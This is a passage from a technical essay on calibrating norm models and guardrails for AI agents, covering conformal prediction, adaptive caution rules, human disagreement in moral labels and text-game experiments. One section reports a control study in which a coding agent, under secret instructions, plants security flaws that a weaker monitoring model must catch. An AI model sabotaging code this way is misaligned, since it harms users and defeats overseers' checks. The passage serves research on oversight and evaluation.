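The most common version is split conformal prediction, in which the developer splits the labelled data into one part for training the model and another for setting the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a recipe that works for any model. Here it is for a norm model with two labels, "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

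Suppose a developer has 99 office actions with human verdicts, none of which the model saw in training. The conformal score of each action is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. For example, an action with a norm score of 0.32 has a probability of 0.68 of being acceptable. Its conformal score is 0.32 if people judged it acceptable and 0.68 if they judged it unacceptable.

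Let α be the error rate the developer will tolerate, here 10%. With n cases, the developer sorts the conformal scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 99, so the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.62, the agent keeps, for each new action, every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

| Norm score | Labels that remain | What the agent does |
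|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | acceptable | acts |
| 0.38 to 0.62 | both | asks |
| Above 0.62 | unacceptable | refuses |

With a norm score of 0.32, the assistant opens the mailbox. Under the cost-based rule it would have asked, because we set an error to be 20 times as bad as a question. With conformal calibration, the developer can express such stakes only through α. For a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest conformal score. If that is 0.70, the assistant asks whenever the norm score is between 0.30 and 0.70, so it would ask about the mailbox.

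A very accurate model can produce a cut-off below 0.5. If the 90th smallest conformal score is 0.30, a label needs a probability of at least 0.70, so neither label qualifies for an action with a norm score of 0.40. Asking a human is sensible in this case too. The robot system KnowNo uses the same kind of calibration to decide when an instruction is too ambiguous to act on without help.

### What the guarantee covers

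Angelopoulos and Bates state the guarantee as follows:

1 − α ≤ P(the correct label remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the example, the correct label remains with a probability between 90% and 91%. If the new action is the same sort of case as the 99 old ones, its conformal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. In 90 of those positions, its score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the correct label remains. The upper limit of 91% also assumes that no scores are tied. The argument holds regardless of the model's quality, but a bad model has high conformal scores, which widen the range in which the agent asks.

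The condition that the new case is of the same sort as the old ones is called exchangeability. Formally, a sequence of cases is exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged (a definition given, for example, in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, 2023). Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but the entries in a log that starts with six months of scheduling requests and ends with six months of payroll requests are not.

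The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have collected. Any particular set gives a somewhat higher or lower figure. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of these figures, which has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for 99 cases and a 10% target. A developer with an unlucky sample could easily end up at 86% without knowing it. With 1,000 cases the figure is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many for most purposes.

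The overall error rate also understates how often the agent errs when it decides alone. Cases in which the agent asks always count as successes, because both labels remain and one of them must be correct. Suppose the agent decides 60 of 100 actions alone and asks about the other 40, and the overall error rate is 10%. All ten errors are then among the 60 actions it decided alone, an error rate of 17%. A developer who wants at most 10% errors among the agent's own decisions needs a stricter overall target.

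### Errors can fall on the violations

The guarantee also averages over all kinds of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one meets a 90% target exactly. They add that the simple recipe above tends to make too many errors in difficult groups and too few in easy ones.

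For an agent, the small group could be the violations. A norm model that gives every action a 0.05 probability of being a violation is useless because it can't distinguish violations from acceptable actions. With this model, each acceptable action has a conformal score of 0.05 and each violation a score of 0.95. If 9 of the 99 past actions broke a norm, the 90th smallest score is 0.05, so only "acceptable" remains for every new action and the agent takes every action it considers. If 10 broke a norm, the 90th smallest score is 0.95, so both labels always remain and the agent asks about every action. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the first the agent lets through every violation.

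A guarantee for each individual situation would be better. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data, if situations vary so finely that none recurs exactly. Past data can't rule out an exception in a situation that has never been observed. A method that guaranteed keeping the right label at least 90% of the time in every situation would therefore have to keep each wrong label at least 90% of the time too. With two labels, both would remain at least 80% of the time, so the agent would ask about at least 80% of its actions.

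The developer can get a guarantee for each of a few broad groups of actions, such as email, files and calendar, by setting a separate threshold for each. They have to choose the groups before looking at the calibration data, and each group needs its own labelled cases. With a 10% target, a group with fewer than about ten cases gives no usable threshold, so the agent has to ask about every action in it.

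### Calibrating on violations alone

The same idea works when actions are grouped by their correct label. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a developer can bound the error rate separately for acceptable and unacceptable actions, given at least about 1/α examples of each. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, applies this to violations only. The developer sorts the norm scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)δ, rounded down, where δ is the share of violations the guardrail may miss. The guardrail then blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold.

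With 99 violations and δ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth lowest score. If that score is 0.21, an agent that can ask would act on its own only when the norm score is below 0.21, and would ask about the mailbox. A new violation scores below the threshold with probability at most 5%, however rare violations are in the agent's work. The useless model from above no longer passes. All its scores are 0.05, so its threshold is also 0.05 and the agent always asks.

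This protection requires many examples of violations. With n examples and a target risk of δ, no score qualifies if (n + 1)δ is less than 1, and the guardrail blocks everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 examples. The protection also covers only a single action. To keep the risk over a 20-step task below 5%, Ray's simplest method divides the target by 20, which gives 0.25% per step and requires at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division but requires comparable tasks with known outcomes.

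Ray tested the method on 23 models that judged 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. Each test used half of the data for calibration, which left too few violations for a 5% target, so all 23 guardrails blocked everything. With a 10% target, a guardrail based on the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions, so an agent that asked a human instead of blocking would interrupt people almost constantly.

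Calibrating on violations also leaves a smaller version of the original problem, because the 5% is now an average over violations. If most of the 99 examples are curt messages and missed greetings, the few that the guardrail fails to catch could include every breach of privacy. The developer could calibrate on breaches of privacy alone, but would need at least 19 examples of them.

### When people disagree about the correct label

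So far we have assumed that every past case has one correct label. When people disagree about an action, developers usually label it by majority vote. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) tests how this affects the guarantee, using an artificial dataset with three overlapping classes where the true probability of each label is known. Sets calibrated against the majority labels contained the true label much less often than intended.

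Calibrating on majority labels gives a 90% guarantee about the majority's verdict, which doesn't extend to the verdict of the person affected. Suppose 32% of people in an office object to each of a hundred different actions, and a norm model confidently predicts that the majority will find each one acceptable. Its conformal scores against the majority labels are low, so the prediction set contains only "acceptable" and the agent acts. The agent is right about the majority every time, but if the person affected is as likely to object as anyone else, it is wrong about that person 32% of the time.

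The proposed remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on several people's verdicts for each action instead of one combined label. Verdicts on the same action resemble each other more than verdicts on different actions, so the calibration examples are no longer exchangeable. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. A developer who wants a 90% guarantee therefore has to set α to 5%.

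If 32% of people object to an action, an agent using this method would have to keep both labels even if it knew the exact split, because either label alone would be wrong too often. It would therefore ask about every such action. As under the cost-based rule, asking is only worthwhile if the agent can ask the owner of the mailbox rather than a random colleague.

### When conditions change

Agents often get new tools, move to other departments, or meet colleagues with different expectations. For data in which cases depend on each other, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee of 1 − α minus three penalties. If the penalties add up to 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes 85%. This helps when a developer can show that the dependence is mild, but the developer can't tell the size of the penalties from the threshold itself.

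The threshold can also change the cases it applies to. An agent whose action is blocked will usually try something else, and its second attempt is not a random draw from the old log. In an invented example from Ray, the second proposal after a block always has a risk score of 0.2, but its probability of being a violation is 60% if the first proposal had a high score and 2% if it had a low one. A log collected without blocking contains no such second attempts. Ray proves that one can't in general tell from such logs how well a guardrail will work once it is switched on.

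Measurements of a safety classifier show how much its performance can vary between types of violation. Llama Guard 3 is a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Ray ran it on 60 hand-made agent actions and on the 132 instructions described above, which come from the security benchmark AgentDojo.

| Test set | Violations missed | Acceptable cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made agent actions | 15% | 9% |
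| AgentDojo instructions | 46% | 10% |

The share of false positives hardly changed, while the share of false negatives tripled. A developer who watched only for complaints about needless blocking would have missed the increase. Ray attributes this to the classifier's categories of harmful content, which only partly match violations of an agent's policies. Both sets are small, and the AgentDojo items are instructions without the context an agent would have, which may account for some of the difference. Neither set tests everyday norms, but a norm model trained on stories about families and friends faces a similar change of material when it judges access to mailboxes, and a threshold calibrated on those stories may fail in the same way.

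Recent bounds for language model safety also depend on the classifier they use. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a guard model checks each claim as a language model writes it, and the language model rewrites any claim that looks too risky. The researchers then measure the average risk on a set of calibration prompts and calculate an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability. For example, if the average risk on 500 prompts is 5%, the bound at 95% confidence is just under 8%, and the extra margin allows for an unlucky calibration sample.

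In tests on two collections of harmful requests, every setting the method approved for a 10% risk limit stayed below that limit. However, the method measures risk by the guard model's estimate that a text is unsafe, without using human judgments. The default guard model, Llama Guard 3, misses nearly half of the violations in the AgentDojo instructions. On similar material, the bound could hold while the true rate of unsafe output was far higher. Likewise, a bound on a norm model's scores would limit what the model counts as a violation, whether or not people would agree.

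### Adjusting caution after each loss

An alternative is to keep changing the threshold while the agent works. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose a method that needs no exchangeability at all. After each action the agent observes a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if somebody objected and 0 if nobody did. It then updates a single number, its level of caution:

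new caution = old caution + step size × (loss − target)

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this form. Lekeufack and colleagues use a number that falls as caution rises, so their formula has the opposite sign. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, an objection raises caution by 0.095 and an action without one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen actions without an objection therefore cancel out one objection, which is how the rule steers towards one objection in every 20 actions.

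In Overman and Bayati's version, the agent picks the action that maximizes usefulness − caution × penalty. The penalty measures how much an action's scores, from one or more overseeing models, differ from those of a fallback action. Suppose the fallback in the mailbox example is to message the colleague and wait. The norm score is 0.32 for the mailbox action and 0.02 for the message, so their penalties are 0.30 and 0. The mailbox action then has a value of 0.80 − 0.30 × caution, and the message has a value of 0.60. The assistant chooses the message once caution reaches 0.67.

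Every situation has a switching point like this. The highest of them is the safe level, above which the agent always takes the fallback action. Overman and Bayati prove that if the fallback action never causes a loss and caution starts no more than one step above the safe level, then after any number of steps

average loss ≤ target + ((safe level − starting caution) / step size + 1) / number of steps

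With a target of 0.05, a step size of 0.1, a starting caution of 0 and an assumed safe level of 1, the bound after 100 steps is 0.05 + (1/0.1 + 1)/100 = 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16. The agent could therefore cause 16 objections in its first 100 actions, although the target was 5. After 1,000 steps the bound is 0.061.

The bound follows from adding up all the updates. The total loss exceeds the target total by exactly the overall rise in caution divided by the step size. Caution can't rise more than one step above the safe level, because no losses occur at or above that level. In the example, it can rise by at most 1.1, which allows at most 1.1/0.1 = 11 losses on top of the planned 5. The proof doesn't depend on where the cases come from, so the bound holds even if somebody picks them to trip up the agent.

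Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The fallback action was to use the least thorough solution, which never contained a planted flaw. A weaker model scored each solution using ten calls. With targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the agent delivered flawed code in 1.3%, 5.0% and 9.7% of cases. In another test, the chance of a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, and the rate of flawed code stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target.

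Without any check, the agent solved 29.0% of the problems and delivered flawed code in 55.0% of cases. With the 5% target, it solved 14.3%, barely more than the 12.0% it would have solved by always using the fallback action. The researchers also ran the method on text-based games, where five copies of one model scored each move, each copy for a different ethical concern.

### What the agent must observe, and what an average allows

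In the coding test, the researchers had planted the flaws themselves, so the rule received the exact loss every time. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) explains that the method requires the agent to see the true outcome afterwards, even if late, and the designer to supply a loss function that turns that outcome into a number. Overman and Bayati show that late information has a limited effect on the bound. If objections can arrive up to 20 steps late, the bound for 100 steps rises from 0.16 to 0.36, but the increase shrinks as the number of steps grows. Random errors in the observed losses also matter less over time if they average to zero.

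Errors in reported objections to a breach of etiquette don't average out in this way, because people often stay silent when something bothers them but rarely complain when nothing did. If only half of all objections reach the agent, the rule keeps the reported rate near 5%, but the real rate can be 10%. A colleague who never learns that the assistant opened their mailbox can't object, so no update happens. A developer could ask a random sample of the people affected, but this takes up their time. The developer could instead use a second model to estimate the losses, but that model may also be wrong.

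A fallback action that never causes a loss may not exist. Lekeufack et al. note that whether one exists depends on the setting and takes specialist knowledge to establish. For example, messaging a colleague is usually harmless, but not if the colleague is at a funeral. If the fallback action draws objections 10% of the time, no level of caution can bring the objection rate down to 5%. The calibration then raises caution without limit, and the agent keeps repeating an action that people dislike.

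Even when both conditions hold, the method controls only the average rate of offenses. If an agent would otherwise offend more often than the target allows, its caution falls during quiet periods until another objection raises it again, so it keeps offending. That may be tolerable when the offenses are clumsy messages, but not when they are leaks of medical records.

A simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues shows that a robot can meet a safety target on average and still fail in a single instance. The robot, simulated using video of a busy crossing, had to reach its goal while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With the smallest of four step sizes, it averaged 3.3 metres but still hit someone. With the three larger step sizes, it adapted quickly enough to avoid collisions.

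A larger step size or a higher starting caution reduces the number of early losses, but the formula never rules out the first one. Even if an agent starts at the safe level, the "+ 1" in its bound allows one loss of the maximum size, however low the target is. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions. For the mailbox, such a check could be a rule that the assistant always asks the owner first, whatever its current level of caution.

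## What human judgments show about disagreement and ignorance

A threshold treats every action with a norm score of 0.5 alike. Suppose the office assistant is considering two such actions. One is to post a reminder of a colleague's birthday in the team chat. Many people have judged actions like this and they disagree, with about half objecting. The other is to let another company's AI agent read the team's calendar. Hardly anyone has judged actions like that, so its score reflects almost no evidence.

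### Why one probability is not enough

A beta distribution, Beta(a, b), can represent the difference between disagreement and ignorance. It describes what the evidence implies about the share of people who would call an action wrong, where a is roughly the number of "wrong" votes behind the estimate and b is roughly the number of "acceptable" votes. The mean is a/(a + b), so Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5. But Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of its probability on shares between 0.40 and 0.60, while Beta(1, 1) makes every share from 0 to 1 equally likely.

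Now the assistant asks one person, who answers "wrong". This adds 1 to a:

- birthday reminder: Beta(50, 50) becomes Beta(51, 50), with a mean of 51/101 = 0.505
- calendar access: Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3 = 0.667

The answer teaches the assistant a lot about calendar access and almost nothing about birthday reminders.

A norm model can learn to tell disagreement from ignorance from pairs of verdicts on the same action, but not from data with one verdict per action. If the share of people who object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, two people agree 67% of the time on average. If the share is always close to one half, they agree about 50% of the time.

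### Scruples: learning from divided votes

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects such votes from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer ETHICS stories, and includes anecdotes on which voters disagreed. It contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 votes, with a median of eight votes per anecdote. Each voter blames the anecdote's writer, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information.

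The researchers also made 10,000 pairs of short actions and, for each pair, asked at least five paid workers which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

An ordinary classifier computes a raw number z for each possible verdict and turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing each eᶻ by their sum. Lourie and colleagues point out that a probability of 0.5 could mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks a verdict or certainty that half of people do. Their Dirichlet-multinomial output layer keeps the values αⱼ = eᶻ, which play the same role as a and b in the beta distribution but work for any number of verdicts. Dividing each αⱼ by their sum A gives the usual probabilities. A, which an ordinary classifier discards, measures how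 certain the model's estimate is.

Training adjusts the model so that the actual votes become as probable as possible. If Yⱼ of N people chose verdict j, the probability of those votes is

P(votes) = N!/∏ Yⱼ! · Γ(A)/Γ(A + N) · ∏ Γ(αⱼ + Yⱼ)/Γ(αⱼ)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With two verdicts and ten voters, this gives the following probabilities.

| Votes | Under Beta(1, 1) | Under Beta(50, 50) |
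|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 say "wrong" | 9.1% | 23.5% |
| 10 of 10 say "wrong" | 9.1% | 0.15% |

Training favours a large sum when people split evenly over each of many similar anecdotes, and a small sum when the votes are unanimous, sometimes one way and sometimes the other, and the text doesn't reveal which to expect.

No model could achieve a perfect score on this data, because even one that predicted exactly what share of people would give each verdict couldn't predict who happened to vote. Lourie and colleagues estimate the best attainable score by first fitting a distribution to the vote shares across the dataset. They then work out which true shares could plausibly lie behind each anecdote's votes, and average the score that a perfect predictor of those shares would get. In simulations, the estimate was within about 3% of the correct value.

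The next table gives results on test data for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. F1 measures how well a model picks the most common verdict, and higher is better. Cross-entropy measures how well its probabilities fit the spread of votes, and lower is better.

| | Anecdotes: F1 | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Action pairs: F1 | Action pairs: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.305 | 1.046 | 0.746 | 0.577 |
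| RoBERTa, Dirichlet-multinomial | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| Humans | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| Estimated best attainable | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

The model came fairly close to the attainable score on the short actions but not on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues suspect it struggled more with following complicated stories than with basic ethical judgments. Current models follow stories far better, so the measured gap is out of date.

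The new layer's advantage seems to come from using all the votes, and probably not from separating disagreement from model uncertainty. In a controlled comparison on the anecdotes, the researchers also trained RoBERTa on the vote shares with an ordinary output layer. This model reached the same cross-entropy as the Dirichlet-multinomial version (1.027) and a higher F1 (0.346 against 0.296).

Neither measure tests whether the sum A becomes small when a situation is unfamiliar. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on Reddit stories to produce a small sum for a question about another company's AI agent. The layer lets a model express ignorance, but it would need a separate test on unfamiliar cases before an agent relied on it to decide when to ask a human.

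### Belief intervals for norms

An older approach describes each norm with an interval instead of a distribution. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1970s, the lower end is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and the upper end is how far the evidence leaves the claim possible. An interval of [0.5, 0.5] means the evidence is evenly balanced, and [0, 1] means there is no evidence.

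Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used such intervals on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, the robot asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether an action, such as talking quietly or walking, was allowed, and the experimenter typed the answers.

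The first answer about an action set its interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1], which represents complete certainty. In the first library, the experimenter answered that talking quietly was not permissible, so the interval was [0, 0]. In the second library, the answer was that it was permissible, and the interval widened to [0, 0.5]. The width measured how much the answers conflicted, not how few there were, so a robot that asked only when the interval was wide would stop after one answer, when it had the least evidence.

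One yes and one no also led to [0.5, 1] for some other actions, presumably because the answers came in the opposite order. With a beta distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1), one answer of each kind gives Beta(2, 2) in either order. These problems come from the robot's rule for updating its intervals. A rule that started at [0, 1] and narrowed the interval with each answer would avoid the false certainty. Ayub and Wagner did not use the intervals to choose actions, leaving that to future work, so their study shows how a robot can store norms but not whether the intervals improve its behaviour.

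### Training on the full spread of labels

Majority labels hide disagreement and can also make an accurate model look miscalibrated. If 32% of people object to each action and a norm model correctly returns 0.32 every time, its preferred verdict always matches the majority's, but its confidence is only 0.68, so its calibration error by the usual measure is 0.32. Recalibrating the model against the majority labels with histogram binning would replace 0.32 with 0, and its output would no longer reflect the objections.

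Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using 100 people's judgments per sentence pair about whether one sentence follows from the other. A predictor that perfectly matched how people's judgments split had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than an ordinary model's 0.14. They propose comparing the predicted split with the real one for each pair.

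Soft-label training applies the same idea to learning. The target for each case is the share of people who chose each label, such as 32% "wrong" and 68% "acceptable", instead of the majority's verdict. Most tests use subjective labels other than norms. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, tried it on judgments about sentence pairs, politeness and ambiguous images. Soft-label training brought predictions closer to the human split without lowering accuracy. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images. A correlation of 0.28 is still too weak for an agent to recognise contested cases reliably.

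In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) hoped that a hate speech model trained on soft labels would be less confident about comments that divided the annotators, but its confidence generally stayed high. Each comment had at most five labels, which may be too few to show how a crowd would split.

They then built a separate estimate of the crowd's opinion, partly from models of individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 items. Their system abstains when the main model's probabilities are far from this estimate. It performed about as well as existing methods on hate speech and better on sentence pairs, which had 100 labels each. But the two estimates can be close even when the answer is unclear, for example if both are 50:50, so they also tested a version that accounts for the main model's own uncertainty.

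*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated for severity by five people. All five agreed on only 4.1% of them. Adjusting a finished model's probabilities brought its predicted shares of ratings much closer to the human shares, and retraining on soft labels added little. But neither method identified which comments were contested. The model's uncertainty scored 0.54 as a detector of disagreement, on a scale where guessing gives 0.50. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, reports a similarly weak signal. Its soft-label models beat a word-counting baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08 on that scale, and they marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

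Studies closer to norms are rarer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers try to make language models match a distribution of human values, but many measure the mismatch. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which sorts texts by moral values, finds that a model can learn the habits of individual annotators, but averaging its predictions for them gave poor estimates of the group's view.

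Russo and colleagues studied verdicts on everyday dilemmas from the same forum as Scruples. Pooling the answers of ten models reduced the average gap to the human share only from 25 to 22 percentage points. Prompting models with sets of values drawn from the reasons people give on each topic produced a much larger improvement, 64%. This method requires human data on the topic, which an agent lacks in an unfamiliar situation.

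One result suggests that an agent may not need to detect disagreement if its goal is to match the majority's judgment. Bisharat and colleagues sent 30% of the comments to human moderators. When they chose those comments by the model's confidence alone, the model agreed with the majority of annotators on 77.0% of the rest. Adding perfect knowledge of where annotators disagreed raised this to 77.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. But matching the majority isn't the goal when an agent must decide what to do about an action that 40% of people object to, because the size of the minority matters to that decision.

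### Language models on clear and ambiguous cases

Early results on moral questions were encouraging. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 language models on 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. They put each question in six forms and sampled several answers to each form. Most models picked the sensible action in the clear scenarios and gave mixed answers in the ambiguous ones.

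The six forms helped to explain mixed answers. Some small models gave firm answers that changed with the order of the options, which is a fault in the model. Others were unsure in every form, even in clear scenarios where people agreed, so consistent uncertainty didn't prove that people disagreed either. Some of the strongest models of the time were also exceptions: GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences in most ambiguous scenarios, and their preferences were largely the same.

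Most models now behave like those exceptions. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on part of the same ambiguous set and found that 19 leaned towards following the rule at stake. For most providers, newer models leaned further that way than older ones. They also compared models with 132 people on 20 scenarios, classifying each response as rule-following, rule-breaking or ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human result in 50% of the scenarios and GPT-4o Mini in 65%.

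A firm answer can still be unstable. When the researchers added details to the dilemmas, the models that followed the rules most strictly shifted their answers about as much as the others did.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. About 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' choices. When given the option to express indecision by flipping a coin, people used it across most scenarios, but models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

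Further training on 3,960 human decisions made four smaller models choose the coin flip much more often, but over 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice. The models also missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive. A developer who checked only the overall rate of indecision would overlook these errors. An office assistant with the same problem would ask a sensible number of questions, but about the wrong actions. These were moral choices about life and death, and results may differ for everyday etiquette.

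Verdicts on everyday conflicts also depend on how someone tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite 2,939 recent posts from the forum behind Scruples without changing the underlying conflicts. Four other models, released in 2024 and 2025, judged who was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
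| A trivial detail or sentence added, changed or removed | 7.5% |
| A new point of view, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The judging instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |

Most of the instability was in ambiguous cases. After a story was rewritten, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. Verdicts were also about twice as likely to change on stories where a model's repeated verdicts varied.

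A developer who measures a norm model's confidence by asking it the same question several times can still be falsely reassured. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96% of the stories, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts in a sample of 100. Describing the action in several ways is a better check, particularly when the agent writes the description that the norm model judges.

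### Acting on a contested case

When an action is unfamiliar, the agent should ask someone who knows the setting, because a few answers can narrow down what people think. When an action is contested, further answers mostly confirm the split. Suppose the mailbox's score of 0.32 comes from 100 votes, as in Beta(32, 68). One more objection raises it to 0.327, which is unlikely to cross any threshold. If the score is instead based on the equivalent of a single vote, as in Beta(0.32, 0.68), one objection raises it to 0.66.

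The agent has three other options in a contested case. It can take a fallback action that few people object to, such as messaging the colleague instead of opening the mailbox. It can follow a local rule. If the company forbids opening other people's mail without written permission, the assistant only has to check whether it has permission, regardless of what share of people would object. Or it can leave the decision to the person affected, which works for a private mailbox but not for a joke in a team chat that affects twenty people in different ways.

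An agent that asks whoever is available may hear only one side. Bisharat and colleagues also examined a dataset in which men and women had labelled short texts as ironic or not. Both groups found irony about equally often, in 32% and 30% of cases, yet their majority verdicts differed on 26% of the texts. For those texts, the verdict an agent received would have depended on whether it asked only men or only women, and the overall rates would not have revealed this. Irony isn't a norm, but an office can divide in the same way between managers and staff or between old and new employees. The available person is also often the one who set the task and wants the invoice found.

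Asking one person can still be useful because the answer can settle who is responsible, even if it settles nothing about the norm. Organisations handle many disputes by letting one person decide. If a team leader decides that birthday reminders go in the team chat, colleagues who dislike them know whom to complain to, and the leader can explain the decision or reverse it. It no longer matters whether the leader agrees with the majority. A norm model can't be held responsible in this way. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a single model verdict on a disputed question can look authoritative and make the question harder to contest.

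For this to work, the agent should record the answer as a decision about a particular case, not as another vote on what people find acceptable. Otherwise, the answers of a leader who is asked fifty questions would gradually replace everyone else's views in the norm model. The agent should probably also tell the leader that people disagree. Bisharat and colleagues recommend showing moderators the predicted split, but they haven't tested whether this improves decisions, and they note that it could bias the moderators. Whoever answers also needs authority over the matter. A team leader can decide what belongs in the team chat, but can't consent for a colleague to have their private mail read.

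## Experiments with norm-guided agents in games

An agent in a text adventure game has to act on its verdicts, unlike the models in the studies of human judgment. It reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open window" and reads what happened. Researchers can mark every harmful act in such a game in advance, so they can measure how often an agent acts harmfully and how far it progresses in the game.

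### The Jiminy Cricket games

Much of this research builds on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures, most of them from the 1980s. Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2021, after a team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking morally relevant events. Each harmful act has a degree from 1 to 3, with rudeness and invasion of privacy at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. An agent's immorality is the sum of the degrees of its harmful acts towards others in one playthrough, and its completion is the share of the available points it earned. The games often reward bad behaviour. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

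The agent uses a small language model to propose commands and a second network to estimate how useful each one is. The norm model is RoBERTa, trained on the everyday part of ETHICS. It receives only the command, in the form "I open window.", without the surrounding scene. It was only 63.4% accurate on a hard test set of everyday moral questions. In the games, it scored a random immoral command higher than a random acceptable one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

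The researchers set the cut-off of 0.39, which has a false positive rate of 10%, by generating 100 commands at each step of the games' expert walkthroughs and looking up which were immoral. They then compared subtracting 10 times the raw score from a command's usefulness Q (the penalty) with subtracting 10 from Q whenever the score is above 0.39 (the cut-off).

Subtracting 10 amounts to a ban in these games. The researchers also tried a milder method, which deducts 0.5 from the agent's reward after it carries out a flagged command, so that it learns to avoid such commands. For comparison, they ran both methods with an oracle, which uses the games' own labels and is never wrong. Each agent played all 25 games from five starting points.

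| Method | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Raw score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Cut-off | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward deduction with norm model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward deduction with oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The cut-off reduced immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text gives a 64% reduction, which doesn't match these figures. It also says that immorality fell in 23 of the 25 games, but the results for each game show a fall in 22 and a rise in three. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, accounted for just over half of the improvement.

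The cut-off had almost no effect on completion, but these agents earned under 4% of the points with or without a norm model. The expert walkthroughs, which earn every point, have an average immorality of 14.12. An agent that could finish the games would therefore face a conflict between winning and behaving well that these agents rarely encountered.

### A noisy score is not a measured uncertainty

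The cut-off beat the raw score on both measures, probably because the raw score penalises acceptable commands by different amounts. Suppose two harmless commands are equally useful, and the norm model gives them scores of 0.02 and 0.20. The raw score lowers the second command's value by 1.8 more than the first's. The agent picks commands with a probability proportional to e^Q, so it becomes about six times less likely to choose the second command than the first. The cut-off treats both alike. It also penalises a violation with a score of 0.45 by the full 10, whereas the raw score subtracts only 4.5.

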